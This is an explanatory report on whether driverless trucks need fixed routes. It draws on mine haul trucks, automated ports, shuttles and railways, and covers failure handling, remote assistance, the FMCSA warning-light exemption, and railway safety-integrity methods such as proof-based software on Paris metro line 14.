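Seeing a situation once also doesn't mean that the software can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to count situations that a system has met fewer than some minimum number of times. If the minimum is five, about 51 percent of runs on the single route in the example would include a situation that the company had met fewer than five times. Across the ten routes, over 99 percent of runs would.

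On the other hand, most new situations are harmless. A cautious driver slows down for an object without knowing what it is, and good software can do the same. The dangerous situations are those the software reliably gets wrong, and Hunter and colleagues warn that average performance statistics can hide them. Suppose a truck misreads a faded lane marking at one exit every time the sun is at a certain angle, which happens on one run in 1,000. The company has a 63 percent chance of discovering this in 1,000 runs on that route, but less than 10 percent in 100 runs. This is a good reason to start with few routes and drive them many times.

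### Mine trucks: variable paths without outside traffic

The best evidence about steering and changing paths comes from open-pit mines. A haul truck there has no rails, and its path changes as the excavators move and the pit gets deeper. However, the mine's operator controls who may enter and tracks every vehicle.

Driverless trucks are well established under these conditions. Komatsu began selling them in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026, by which time its customers' driverless fleets had moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes (Komatsu, 2026). According to the trade site Mining Technology, there were 3,832 driverless haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier, with 2,090 in China and 1,024 in Australia. Growth has continued since, and *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports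 that one Chinese supplier, CiDi, had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 mines and quarries by July 2026. Mines can also convert trucks they already own. *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, 2026) reports that the 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill, in Western Australia, have moved over 500 million tonnes.

The mine's control system assigns each truck a stretch of path called a permission line, much as a signaller gives a train a movement authority. Drivers of other vehicles can see the line on a screen. If one of those vehicles strays into it, the truck brakes.

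#### What still goes wrong

In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 official summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. In 18 cases, the most common kind, a vehicle with a human driver entered a driverless truck's permission line (the path the truck is cleared to drive), and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten cases, a truck lost its grip on a wet road.

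WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision that shows how control can fail. A controller sent a driverless truck into a right turn at a junction that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart had not realised where the truck was going. The truck was doing about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

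In a near miss described in WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025), a communications trailer failed and some vehicles lost their network connection. Two driverless trucks stopped because they were near the disconnected vehicles. Staff thought the trucks had lost their own connections and sent two people to drive them away. As they were about to climb aboard, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles in the control system, which removed the reason for stopping. The trucks had not detected anyone trying to board, and both sounded their horns and drove off. One person got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way.

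An operator that controls its route still can't control the weather. In March 2019, two driverless trucks travelling at 27 and 14 km/h collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine. According to Mining Technology, the state's director of mine safety said BHP had not limited the trucks' speed for the rain. But mines caused some of the slippery roads themselves, because water trucks had sprayed too much water to keep down the dust.

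The union at Escondida, a BHP copper mine in Chile, reported in August 2025 that one driverless truck had hit a shovel and another had overturned. BHP replied that one incident had happened in March and that the other had put nobody in danger (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*). The union pointed out that people still maintain the mine's roads.

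It is hard to say how much safer driverless haul trucks are. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examined 998 incidents at one mine in Western Australia. Driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, only about 11 percent fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90 percent in the mine's overall incident rate while it was introducing automation. Both figures could be correct, since the second compares the whole mine at two dates rather than two kinds of truck. But if the trucks differed so little, better roads or procedures may account for much of the fall. Neither figure shows how serious the incidents were, and a driverless truck that stops for a harmless rock may add to the count. Pascoe and colleagues found that the main hazard changed from drivers'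 lack of awareness to the condition of the road.

The mines show that machines can steer heavy trucks along changing paths for years without drivers, but they are a weaker test of unfamiliar roads. A mine has a few dozen kilometres of road, and the people who assign the paths also build and survey them, so they have already mapped any new place a truck goes.

### Ports: the difficulty of mixed traffic

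Container ports have used driverless vehicles for even longer. Hutchison Ports says the first automated guided vehicles ran at its ECT Delta terminal in Rotterdam in the 1990s. They carry containers between the ships' cranes and the stacks. The destination changes with each container, but the terminal keeps people and ordinary trucks out of the area.

Automated container terminals are still a minority. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some form of automation, about 9 percent of the main ones. On 8 September 2026 the crane maker Konecranes handed over its 1,000th guided vehicle to a terminal on Rotterdam's Maasvlakte, according to APM Terminals' *1000th AGV Handover Ceremony* (2026). A controlled site doesn't guarantee success. In 2022, after six years, Auckland's port gave up trying to automate its container carriers and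 wrote off NZ$65 million.

The industry's next step is to run driverless vehicles alongside vehicles that have drivers. Konecranes has been testing a tractor for this purpose and describes it as fundamentally different from its guided vehicles, because the tractor has to avoid collisions with traffic that the terminal's software does not direct. This is a new engineering problem even if the yard's layout stays the same.

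At Laem Chabang in Thailand, Hutchison Ports runs driverless trucks among ordinary ones. It put up landmarks and signs to help the trucks at junctions, introduced new traffic rules, and set out to train more than 30,000 outside truck drivers in how to behave around them. A port can do this because it can refuse entry to anyone who ignores the rules, but a company running driverless trucks on Interstate 45 can't train the other drivers.

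There are still only a few of the newer tractors. The Maasvlakte terminal that received the 1,000th guided vehicle had ten automated tractors in April 2026 and planned to have 30, according to Terberg Special Vehicles' *APM Terminals Maasvlakte II, Embotech and Terberg expand Automated Terminal Tractor fleet* (2026).

### Trams and shuttles: fixed routes in open traffic

Trams and shuttle buses have the opposite combination. They repeat a short route all day, among traffic that nobody directs.

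A tram should be easier to automate than a truck because the rails steer it. In 2018, Siemens and the transport company in Potsdam, Germany, demonstrated a self-driving tram on six kilometres of the city's network, with a driver aboard to supervise. The tram used cameras, radar and lidar to watch for cars and pedestrians, much as a self-driving truck does. The city's trams still have drivers.

Driverless shuttles spread further, usually at the speed of a bicycle and with an attendant. The French company Navya sold roughly 200 before it went into receivership in 2023. In November 2017, a delivery truck reversing into an alley in Las Vegas hit one of its shuttles, within hours of the shuttle starting public service on a loop of just over half a mile. The shuttle had detected the truck and stopped, as its designers intended, but it stayed where it was as the truck backed into it. A human driver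 would probably have reversed or sounded the horn. The attendant could not reach the manual controls in time. Heavy Duty Trucking's *NTSB Ends Investigation into Driverless Shuttle Accident* (2019) reports that federal investigators appeared to spread responsibility between the truck driver and the shuttle.

In February 2020 a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly at about 7 mph and a passenger fell from a seat. Regulators suspended passenger service on all 16 of the maker's American shuttles. In August 2021 a Toyota shuttle hit a visually impaired athlete at a crossing in the Paralympic village in Tokyo, even though staff were aboard.

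The developers of these vehicles had mapped each short route in detail, and the trouble came from a reversing truck, a sudden stop and a pedestrian. The shuttles show that a fixed route helps little if a system can't deal with other people. They don't show that the problem can't be solved, because shuttle makers had much less money and weaker technology than today's truck developers. Gatik now runs driverless trucks on fixed routes in ordinary traffic.

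The comparison across vehicles looks like this:

| Vehicle | Does it steer itself? | Route | Other traffic | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | No | Fixed | Controlled | Routine since the 1980s |
| Mine haul truck | Yes | Variable, on one site | Controlled | Since 2008; 3,832 trucks by July 2025 |
| Port guided vehicle | Yes | Variable, on one site | Controlled | Since the 1990s |
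| Street tram | No | Fixed | Open | Trials |
| Low-speed shuttle | Yes | Fixed | Open | Small fleets, mostly with attendants |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Variable, in a mapped city | Open | More than 100 million miles by autumn 2025 |

Other traffic seems to be the main obstacle to automating driving, more so than a variable route. Machines without rails or fixed paths have worked without drivers for decades on sites that an operator controls. Trams run on rails along fixed paths, but they still need drivers in the street. Once Waymo's robotaxis could drive safely in city traffic, the company did not have to restrict passengers to a few routes, and a car can take a different path on every trip.

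The vehicles in this comparison differ in more than their routes. Mining companies pay high wages in remote places, so they gain more from removing a driver than a tram operator does, and a mistake in a mine endangers fewer people. Waymo's robotaxis stay within cities it has mapped, so they show only that software can handle many combinations of known streets, which is easier than handling streets it has never seen.

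### Driving in an unfamiliar place

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a program to imitate human drivers in 3,200 short traffic scenes from Boston, then tested it on unfamiliar streets in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its goal in only 42 percent of scenes. But a program trained the same way on Singapore traffic reached its goal in just 55 percent, so much of the failure probably came from the small amount of training data rather than the change of city.

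The researchers then let copies of the Boston program practise among themselves on Singapore's map, without showing them how anyone in Singapore drives. The success rate rose to between 87 and 94 percent. Practice on Boston's map helped much less. The table shows how the failures in Singapore changed. The first two rows overlap slightly because some vehicles both left the road and hit something.

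| Type of failure | Before practice | After practice on Singapore's map |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Hit another vehicle | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving the road less often. That fits the idea that much of the difficulty of a new place is its layout, which a company can learn from a map before it sends a truck. The practice took 72 hours of computing on one type of AI chip, which costs far less than recording thousands of human drivers.

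The experiment is a poor test of problems that can arise on any road. In the main results, the same program controlled all the moving vehicles, so there were few erratic drivers. The simulator also gave the program the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes, which a real truck has to work out from its sensors. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't make a system ready for real roads, and that local driving customs are hard to learn from a map.

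Performance also dropped sharply in other studies. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a system that plans directly from camera images. After training only in Boston, its plans led to a collision in 0.01 percent of cases there and in 0.10 to 0.51 percent in three districts of Singapore. Letting the system adjust itself while it ran recovered between 8 and 46 percent of the lost performance. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three systems trained in one simulated town completed on average only 6 to 14 percent of their tasks in four other towns. A town with a large highway layout was among the hardest, which is discouraging for trucks.

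Several methods can reduce the loss. *RoCA* (2025) added a module that made a planner more reliable in a new city even without retraining. *CityGen* (2026) generates artificial training pictures from a new city's map and sample images, so nobody has to label real ones.

These academic systems learned from far less data than Waymo's or Aurora's, and from only one town or city, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about commercial trucks. Larger systems seem to work better in new places. Wang and colleagues cite the British developer Wayve, whose system can drive in new cities without local training if they are similar enough to those it was trained on, but still needs local examples where traffic behaves very differently.

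### How fast the map can grow

Developers' expansion suggests that the first place takes by far the longest. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 but didn't open to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta followed within about a year. Aurora's quick move from Dallas–Houston to Dallas–Laredo fits this pattern. Most of the difficulty therefore doesn't seem to be specific to each place, since otherwise each new one would take about as long as the last. But some of the speed-up came from more money, more staff and friendlier regulators.

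Even so, a company that prepares one road at a time would take a long time to cover the interstate system. Aurora went from 240 miles of driverless highway in May 2025 to about 1,700 by June 2026, or roughly 1,350 miles a year. At that rate, the rest of the system would take about 35 years. Aurora could go faster by surveying several highways at once, but with so few trucks it has had little reason to hurry.

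The number of possible journeys grows much faster than the number of prepared miles. Suppose a company prepares ten stretches of highway that join eleven cities without any loops. A truck can then travel between any of the 55 pairs of cities. Aurora did this on a small scale when it joined its Fort Worth–El Paso route to its El Paso–Phoenix route. A carrier with enough prepared highway could choose a different path for each load, much as a robotaxi does, without using unprepared roads.

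That would make the highway part of a variable route manageable, but the country has about four million miles of public road, and most loads begin and end well away from an interstate. A carrier could have a driver make the first trip to each new address while the truck's sensors record the route. For a customer who orders one load a year, that trip might never be worth the cost.

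## What happens when something fails

Even on a familiar route, a truck's tyres can burst and its computers can crash. Railways respond to nearly every fault by stopping the train. A truck can't always stop safely, because the traffic behind it keeps moving.

### Brakes that apply when something breaks

George Westinghouse patented the basic design of the automatic railway air brake in 1872. The locomotive supplies compressed air to a pipe that runs the length of the train, and each wagon has its own air tank and a valve connected to the pipe. While the pressure in the pipe holds, the valve keeps the brakes off. When the pressure falls, the valve lets air from the tank push the brake blocks against the wheels. A driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose has the same effect. If the train breaks in two, both halves lose pressure and stop.

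This kind of design is called fail-safe, because a fault puts the equipment into its safe state. However, the wagons don't all brake together, because even in an emergency the drop in pressure travels along the pipe at only about 280 metres per second. The last wagon of a 2.4-kilometre train therefore starts to brake almost nine seconds after the first. Electronically controlled brakes, like the ones Rio Tinto fitted, avoid the delay by sending the command to every wagon at once.

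Railways apply the same principle to communications. Under ETCS Level 2, for example, a railway can set its trains to brake if they receive nothing from the control centre for a certain time. A stopped train still occupies its section of track, so the signalling should keep other trains out. Before railways had such equipment, a crew member had to walk back along the line with flags and flares to warn the next train. Drivers still do something similar when their trucks break down.

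### When stopping is not enough

Stopping can be the wrong response even on a railway. In November 1972 a fire broke out on a night express in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. The crew stopped the train in the tunnel, as the rules required, and 30 people died. Japan's national railway later changed the rule so that a burning train would keep going until it left the tunnel.

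A stopped train can also leave people stranded. In December 2009 five Eurostar trains broke down in the Channel Tunnel after snow got into their electrical equipment and melted, and more than 2,000 passengers were stuck, many of them overnight. Those trains had crews, but Vancouver's SkyTrain runs without them. When an electrician accidentally cut the power to SkyTrain's control systems in July 2014, trains stopped between stations across the network. Some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track before staff reached them.

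Help takes longer to arrive in remote places. A response team based 150 kilometres from a broken-down ore train might need two hours to reach it by road. On a single track, every train behind it has to wait.

The worst recent failure of this kind in the Pilbara involved a train with a driver. On 5 November 2018, a control cable separated on a loaded BHP ore train of 268 wagons. The electronic brakes stopped the train, as they should, and the driver climbed down to inspect it. According to BHP, those brakes released automatically after an hour, with the driver still outside, and nobody had set the separate emergency air brake as the company's procedures required. The train rolled away with nobody aboard and travelled 92 kilometres at an average of about 110 km/h. Controllers deliberately derailed it at a set of points, and nobody was hurt.

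The fail-safe system had worked at first, but stopping a heavy train is easier than holding it on a slope for hours. Brakes leak air and batteries run down, so crews secure a parked train with handbrakes, which someone has to apply wagon by wagon. A railway that removes its drivers still needs a way to secure parked trains.

### A burst tyre at 65 mph

Heavy trucks also have fail-safe brakes. Springs apply the parking brakes unless air pressure holds the springs back. If an American truck loses air, the springs start to apply the brakes when the pressure falls to between 20 and 45 pounds per square inch. The truck then stops wherever it is, which may be the middle lane of an interstate.

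A driverless truck's backup steering and brakes therefore have to keep it under control until it reaches somewhere better. Engineers call this fail-operational design. Suppose the right front tyre bursts while a truck is in the right-hand lane at 65 mph. With gentle braking and a clear shoulder, the next minute might go like this:

| What the truck does | Time since the burst | Distance travelled |
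|---|---|---|
| Holds its lane while the system confirms the fault | 2 seconds | 60 m |
| Turns on its hazard lights and slows to 45 mph | 20 seconds | 500 m |
| Moves onto the shoulder | 24 seconds | 580 m |
| Brakes to a stop | 44 seconds | 780 m |

The first two seconds are the most urgent. The burst tyre drags the truck to the right, and a truck in a standard lane has only about half a metre to spare on each side, so the steering has to correct almost at once. Braking hard would make the truck harder to control by shifting more weight onto the damaged wheel. In early 2023 Kodiak released film of one of its trucks staying in its lane after a deliberate blowout on a test track. This showed that software can manage the first step, but a test track has no traffic to complicate the later steps.

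The system also has to choose where to stop. A rest area or an exit is best, if the truck can get there. When one of a pair of trailer tyres bursts, the other can often carry the load for a few miles at low speed, although it may overheat and fail too. If a front tyre is damaged, the truck usually has to stop on the shoulder. The standard paved shoulder on an interstate is ten feet wide and the truck is eight and a half, so even a perfectly parked truck has only 18 inches to spare. If there is no shoulder, or the steering has failed, the truck may have to stop in its lane.

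Any of these can count as the minimal risk condition, even though a truck stopped in a live lane at night may still be in serious danger.

#### Losing a sensor

A broken sensor shortens the distance at which the system can detect obstacles. Suppose the long-range lidar fails and the remaining sensors are reliable only to 80 metres. If the truck takes one second to react and then brakes at 2.6 m/s², it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 40 mph or slower.

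Slowing from 65 to 40 mph at 1 m/s² takes 11 seconds and about 260 metres. For most of that time, the truck is going too fast for its remaining sensors. The system can rely partly on what the lidar detected just before failing, but a car may have stopped since then. Braking harder would shorten this period but raise the risk of being hit from behind. Overlapping sensors are the better solution because losing one removes less of the truck's view.

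If the main computer fails, a backup has to steer using whatever sensors it can still read. The backup only has to get the truck to a stopping place, so its software can be much simpler than the main system's. But it still has to detect vehicles on the shoulder and judge whether there is room to move over.

#### Misjudging what has happened

Pulling over is normally safe, but it can do harm if the system is wrong about the situation. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then assessed the collision incorrectly and started to pull over while she was under the car, dragging her about 20 feet.

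A truck's software has to make similar choices. If the trailer is on fire, the truck should stop well away from other vehicles. If the truck may have hit somebody, it should stay where it is, even in a live lane. The software therefore has to diagnose the problem before it can choose a response, whereas a train's fail-safe brakes work the same way whatever has gone wrong.

### What remote staff can do

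Developers have staff in an office who can help when a truck has trouble. In remote assistance, a person answers a question from the system or suggests a path, and the truck still drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes while watching video from the truck.

Remote driving suits low speeds. Kodiak has worked with the German company Vay on using it to move trucks slowly out of awkward places. At 65 mph, a remote driver would respond far too slowly in an emergency. If the video and the returning command take 0.3 seconds together, and the person needs 1.5 seconds to react, the truck travels 52 metres before the command reaches it, and by then a burst front tyre could have pulled it off the road.

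The difference between trains and trucks is clearest when the connection is lost. A train that loses its radio link can brake, because the signalling protects it once it stops. Long stretches of highway in West Texas have poor mobile coverage, and a truck that stopped in every gap would create a hazard each time. The truck therefore has to keep driving without the link and, like any Level 4 vehicle, be able to reach a safe stop without remote advice.

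Once the truck has stopped, a slow connection matters less. Remote staff can look through the cameras, call the police or a mechanic, and redirect other trucks in the fleet, but they can't look under the trailer, smell an overheating brake or change a wheel. Anyone who comes to do those things needs a reliable way to switch the self-driving system off so that the truck won't move. In the Western Australian near miss, two driverless mine trucks drove off as people were about to board them.

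A surge of requests can also overwhelm remote staff. If each of 200 trucks needs three minutes of help once every ten hours, that keeps one person busy on average. But if a storm causes 40 trucks to need help at once and four people are on duty, the last truck waits almost half an hour. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its robotaxis could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some sent staff requests for confirmation, and the company said a surge in these requests caused delays that added to congestion.

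### The warning-triangle dispute

American rules for a stopped truck rely on a driver who can get out. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, describes the requirement in its decision *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than normal traffic, the driver must turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices. Most drivers carry three reflective triangles for this purpose.

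The usual positions for the warning triangles are about 10 and 100 feet behind the truck and 100 feet in front, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). On a divided highway, the two farther triangles both go behind the truck, at 100 and 200 feet. If a bend or hilltop within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver has to place a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

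A driverless truck can't do any of this. In early 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which later shelved its trucks, asked to use flashing amber lights mounted high on the cab instead. The Federal Register's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2023) shows that they requested a five-year exemption. They also needed permission for the flashing, since the rules required these lights to burn steadily.

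The lights can come on as soon as the truck stops, nobody has to walk along a highway, and passing trucks can't blow them over. But on a typical truck they are about 60 feet in front of the back of the trailer, so a triangle 200 feet behind the trailer is 260 feet closer to approaching traffic. At 65 mph, a car covers that distance in 2.7 seconds. A bright light may make up for this on a straight road, where drivers can see it from farther away, but around a bend they may not see it until they are close to the truck.

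#### Two tests and a refusal

Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test the lights on a closed track with 48 drivers, half by day and half at night. The drivers came across a stopped truck on the shoulder, in their own lane or just after a curve. Overall, they said they preferred the lights. But in daylight after the curve, 9 of 12 drivers noticed and recognised the truck when it had lights, compared with 12 of 12 when it had triangles.

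FMCSA called this result significantly worse, which is too strong for such a small test. If drivers were equally likely to miss a truck with either device, all three misses would still occur with the lights about one time in nine. The result can't establish that the lights are worse, and it is even weaker evidence that they are as good. It is a reason to run a larger test on sharper curves.

Aurora ran its own test on Interstate 45 in Texas. It parked a truck on the shoulder and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. The share that responded was 2.75 percent higher overall with the lights than with triangles, but the lights did slightly worse in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. Aurora had tested them for only eight minutes in each combination, or 64 minutes in all.

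Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so drivers who moved over might have been reacting to the truck itself. People seem to have switched on the lights in both studies, so neither showed that an automated system would do it in time.

FMCSA refused the request in December 2024. Of the 51 public comments, 25 were broadly in favour, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral. The agency objected mainly to the request's breadth. Waymo and Aurora had asked for an exemption that would cover every company with Level 4 trucks, anywhere in the country, and allow "any configuration of similar effectiveness". FMCSA thought the description of the lights was too vague to enforce and the data too thin for a national exemption. It also wanted evidence about bad weather, different trailers and electrical failure. It left open the possibility of a narrower exemption for named companies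 using a specified design.

#### From lawsuit to exemption

Aurora sued in 2025. That October the Department of Transportation gave it temporary permission to use the lights, and the court case ended two weeks later, according to Land Line's *The regulation blocking driverless trucks* (2025). The permission was a three-month waiver that FMCSA kept renewing.

These waivers addressed several of the agency's earlier objections. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), which covers January to April, required at least one rear-facing light on each side of the cab and one facing forward, all at least 100 inches above the ground. The lights needed backup power and had to come on within ten minutes. The trucks had to run mainly on interstates, and operators had to report any crash involving a stopped truck within five days.

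In April 2026 the agency published Aurora's application for a new five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) reports that Aurora had 109 heavy trucks and expected to have thousands within five years. Aurora relied on the same two studies and its experience under the first waiver. Over three months, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used the lights for nearly ten hours in total, without a malfunction or a collision.

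The lights matter only while a truck is stopped, so the half-million miles are a poor measure of how much they were tested. Even if stopped trucks were hit once every ten hours on average, an appalling rate, there would be a 37 percent chance of no collision in ten hours. The waiver showed that the lights turned on reliably but provided almost no evidence about whether they prevent crashes.

OOIDA, the small truckers' association, objected that Aurora's research didn't cover enough kinds of road, weather, trailer and failure. It had argued since 2023 that triangles keep working when a truck loses all its power. Backup power makes such a loss less likely, but doesn't help if a crash or fire destroys the lights. Land Line counted 364 public comments, many from truck drivers who opposed the exemption. One of them, Michael Eaton, argued that the main purpose of triangles is "not simply visibility,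 but advance warning distance".

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators took the opposite view, calling the triangle rule an "antiquated practice", according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force behind warning device study* (2026). It argued that sending a driver out to place triangles might be more dangerous than the stopped truck itself. This is a serious argument for changing the rule for every truck. It helps Aurora's case less, because a truck with nobody aboard has no driver to protect, though the risk still matters for mechanics and police who come to help.

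The company IMAMS has proposed an illuminated sign above the trailer's rear doors, which would put the warning closer to approaching traffic. But tractors often swap trailers, so carriers would have to fit signs to many trailers.

FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026. It runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031, according to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026). The lights must come on within five minutes, half the time the waiver allowed, and must have backup power. Trucks can use them only within the operating area their developer has validated, and can't carry passengers or hazardous materials. Operators must report to FMCSA every year and notify it within five days of certain crashes involving a stopped truck.

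FMCSA concluded from Aurora's evidence that, under the new conditions, the lights would be at least as safe as triangles. The design is much more specific than it was in 2023, and the agency will receive data to check its decision. But the exemption is still open to any company in the industry that notifies FMCSA and shows that it meets the conditions. The evidence on how drivers react at a bend is also still limited. The agency has largely dealt with its complaint about vague equipment and poor monitoring, but has accepted more uncertainty about the lights themselves than it did in 2024.

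### What a fixed route adds

A fixed route can reduce that uncertainty. Before service begins, engineers can measure the shoulders, mark bridges that have none, and list the bends and hilltops that would hide a stopped truck. If a tyre fails just before one of these places, the software can stop the truck early or, if the damage allows, continue to a safer spot. At 45 mph, a truck takes 40 seconds to cross half a mile of road without a shoulder, so the software has to choose before the truck gets there. Engineers can also find the gaps in mobile coverage and make sure the truck doesn't need remote advice there.

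Recovery is also easier to organise on a fixed route. On the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston, two crews, one based 60 miles from each end, could reach any point within about an hour at 60 mph. They could carry the right spare parts for the model of truck used on that route and learn how to switch it off and restart it. Covering the whole interstate system at the same spacing would take about 400 crews.

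A carrier wouldn't have to employ everyone who attends to its broken-down trucks. Most truck drivers already call a roadside service for a burst tyre, and those services cover far more of the country than any developer's routes. Their mechanics would need training and a way to contact the company's remote staff. The expense of breakdowns is therefore a weaker argument against variable routes than it seems, at least on major highways.

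The stopping places are harder to replace. A survey gives the system a list of places to try, though roadworks or another broken-down truck may be blocking a shoulder on that list. On a road the truck has never driven, the software would have to find a stopping place with the truck's own sensors, even when a broken sensor is the reason for stopping.

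## How safety can be shown

A developer that can describe what its truck should do after a burst tyre or a broken lidar still has to convince other people that the truck will do it, before they have seen it happen thousands of times. Railway engineers have a long-established way of making such an argument for train protection. It relies on stating exactly what the equipment must never do, which is much harder for software that has to recognise a person in the road.

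### Setting a target for each failure

Railway engineers begin by listing hazards, such as a train receiving authority to enter an occupied section of track. For each one they decide how often the railway could tolerate it, and then work backwards to the equipment faults that could cause it. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), which is a target for how rarely it may fail dangerously:

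| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | At least 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | At least 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | At least 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | At least 11,000 years |

Interlockings and automatic train protection normally have to meet SIL 4. The target is this strict because the risk adds up across a fleet. If 1,000 trains each run for 6,000 hours a year and each train's protection fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the railway can expect a dangerous failure about once in 17 years.

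No single computer is that reliable, so engineers use two and have the train stop if their answers differ. Suppose each computer makes a dangerous error at random once in 100,000 hours, and the comparison catches any lone error within an hour. The other computer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making an error during that hour. Since either computer could err first, both would err within the same hour about once in five billion hours, which is well beyond what SIL 4 requires.

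This arithmetic works for random hardware faults, but not for mistakes in the software. Two computers running the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. The European railway standards therefore don't require engineers to calculate a failure rate for software. EN 50126 covers hazards and targets, EN 50129 covers the signalling equipment and its safety case, and EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, covers how to write the software. Stricter SILs call for more demanding methods. For SIL 4, EN 50128 strongly recommends mathematical proof, and someone independent of the designers has to assess the work.

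### Proving the software on Paris line 14

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 as a driverless line. Its supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, in which engineers state what must always be true and then prove that no step of the program can make it false.

A toy version shows how this works. Let A(b) be the number of trains that hold authority for block b. The rule is that A(b) ≤ 1 for every block, and the program can do only two things:

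- Grant a block, which it may do only if A(b) = 0. Afterwards A(b) = 1.
- Release a block, which it may do only if A(b) = 1 and the train has left. Afterwards A(b) = 0.

At the start, every A(b) is 0, so the rule holds. If the rule holds before either step, it also holds afterward. It therefore holds after any number of steps in any order, including sequences no tester would think to try.

Real software needs many more rules. Engineers write an abstract description and then add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version does only what the previous one allowed. The last version is close enough to ordinary code that a program can translate it. According to Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, the software for line 14 needed about 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proofs. Software found more than 90% of the proofs automatically, and engineers guided it through the rest.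 Later testing and years of service revealed no errors in the proved software.

A proof about software can't rule out a faulty chip, so the computers also attached a check code to every value and stopped the train if the code came out wrong. The proof couldn't show that the inputs were true either. In the toy example, the input "the train has left" comes from a detector on the track. If the detector is wrong, the program can follow its rule and still cause a collision.

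### Why the proof doesn't extend to perception

To prove something similar about a truck, engineers would have to state a rule such as "if there is a person in the lane within 150 metres, the software reports one". A block is either occupied or not, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels and laser points represent a person. Developers instead train a neural network on millions of examples, which produces a very large set of numbers with no separate rule to check it against. Faster proof tools wouldn't solve this because they wouldn't supply the missing definition of a person.

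Engineers can prove narrower claims. For example, they can sometimes prove that a network will still detect the pedestrian in a particular photograph if no pixel changes by more than 1 percent. That proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian seen from behind, or a different person carrying a mattress.

H and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the European railway standards provide no concrete way to approve machine learning in train control. In a 2020 review of several industries, Fisher and colleagues found that most standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty, and that engineers had no way to convert the written rules into a form that software could check.

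Duplicating the sensors also helps less than duplicating the computers. If a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both should miss the same person only one time in a million. But someone in black clothing at night is hard to see on camera and also reflects less laser light. If both sensors miss one person in 10,000 for a shared reason like this, the combined system misses about 100 times as many people as it would if the failures were unrelated.

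### Three collisions under train protection

Railway assurance has failed too, for reasons other than an error in a proof. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metrorail train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), records that nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and that ambulances took 52 people to hospital.

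The signalling system had stopped detecting the stationary train. METRO Magazine's *NTSB* (2009) explains that a track circuit's transmitter produced a stray signal that resembled a valid one and reached the receiver without passing through the rails. The train's wheels therefore could not divert it, and the system treated the section as empty.

The transit authority already knew of a similar fault, which had caused two near-collisions at another station in 2005. Archived data later showed that the circuit there had been malfunctioning since at least 1988. After the near-collisions, the authority devised a better test but did not make sure that staff used it across the network. The test would have found the Fort Totten fault, according to *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA's lack of safety culture*, a trade-press summary of the findings.

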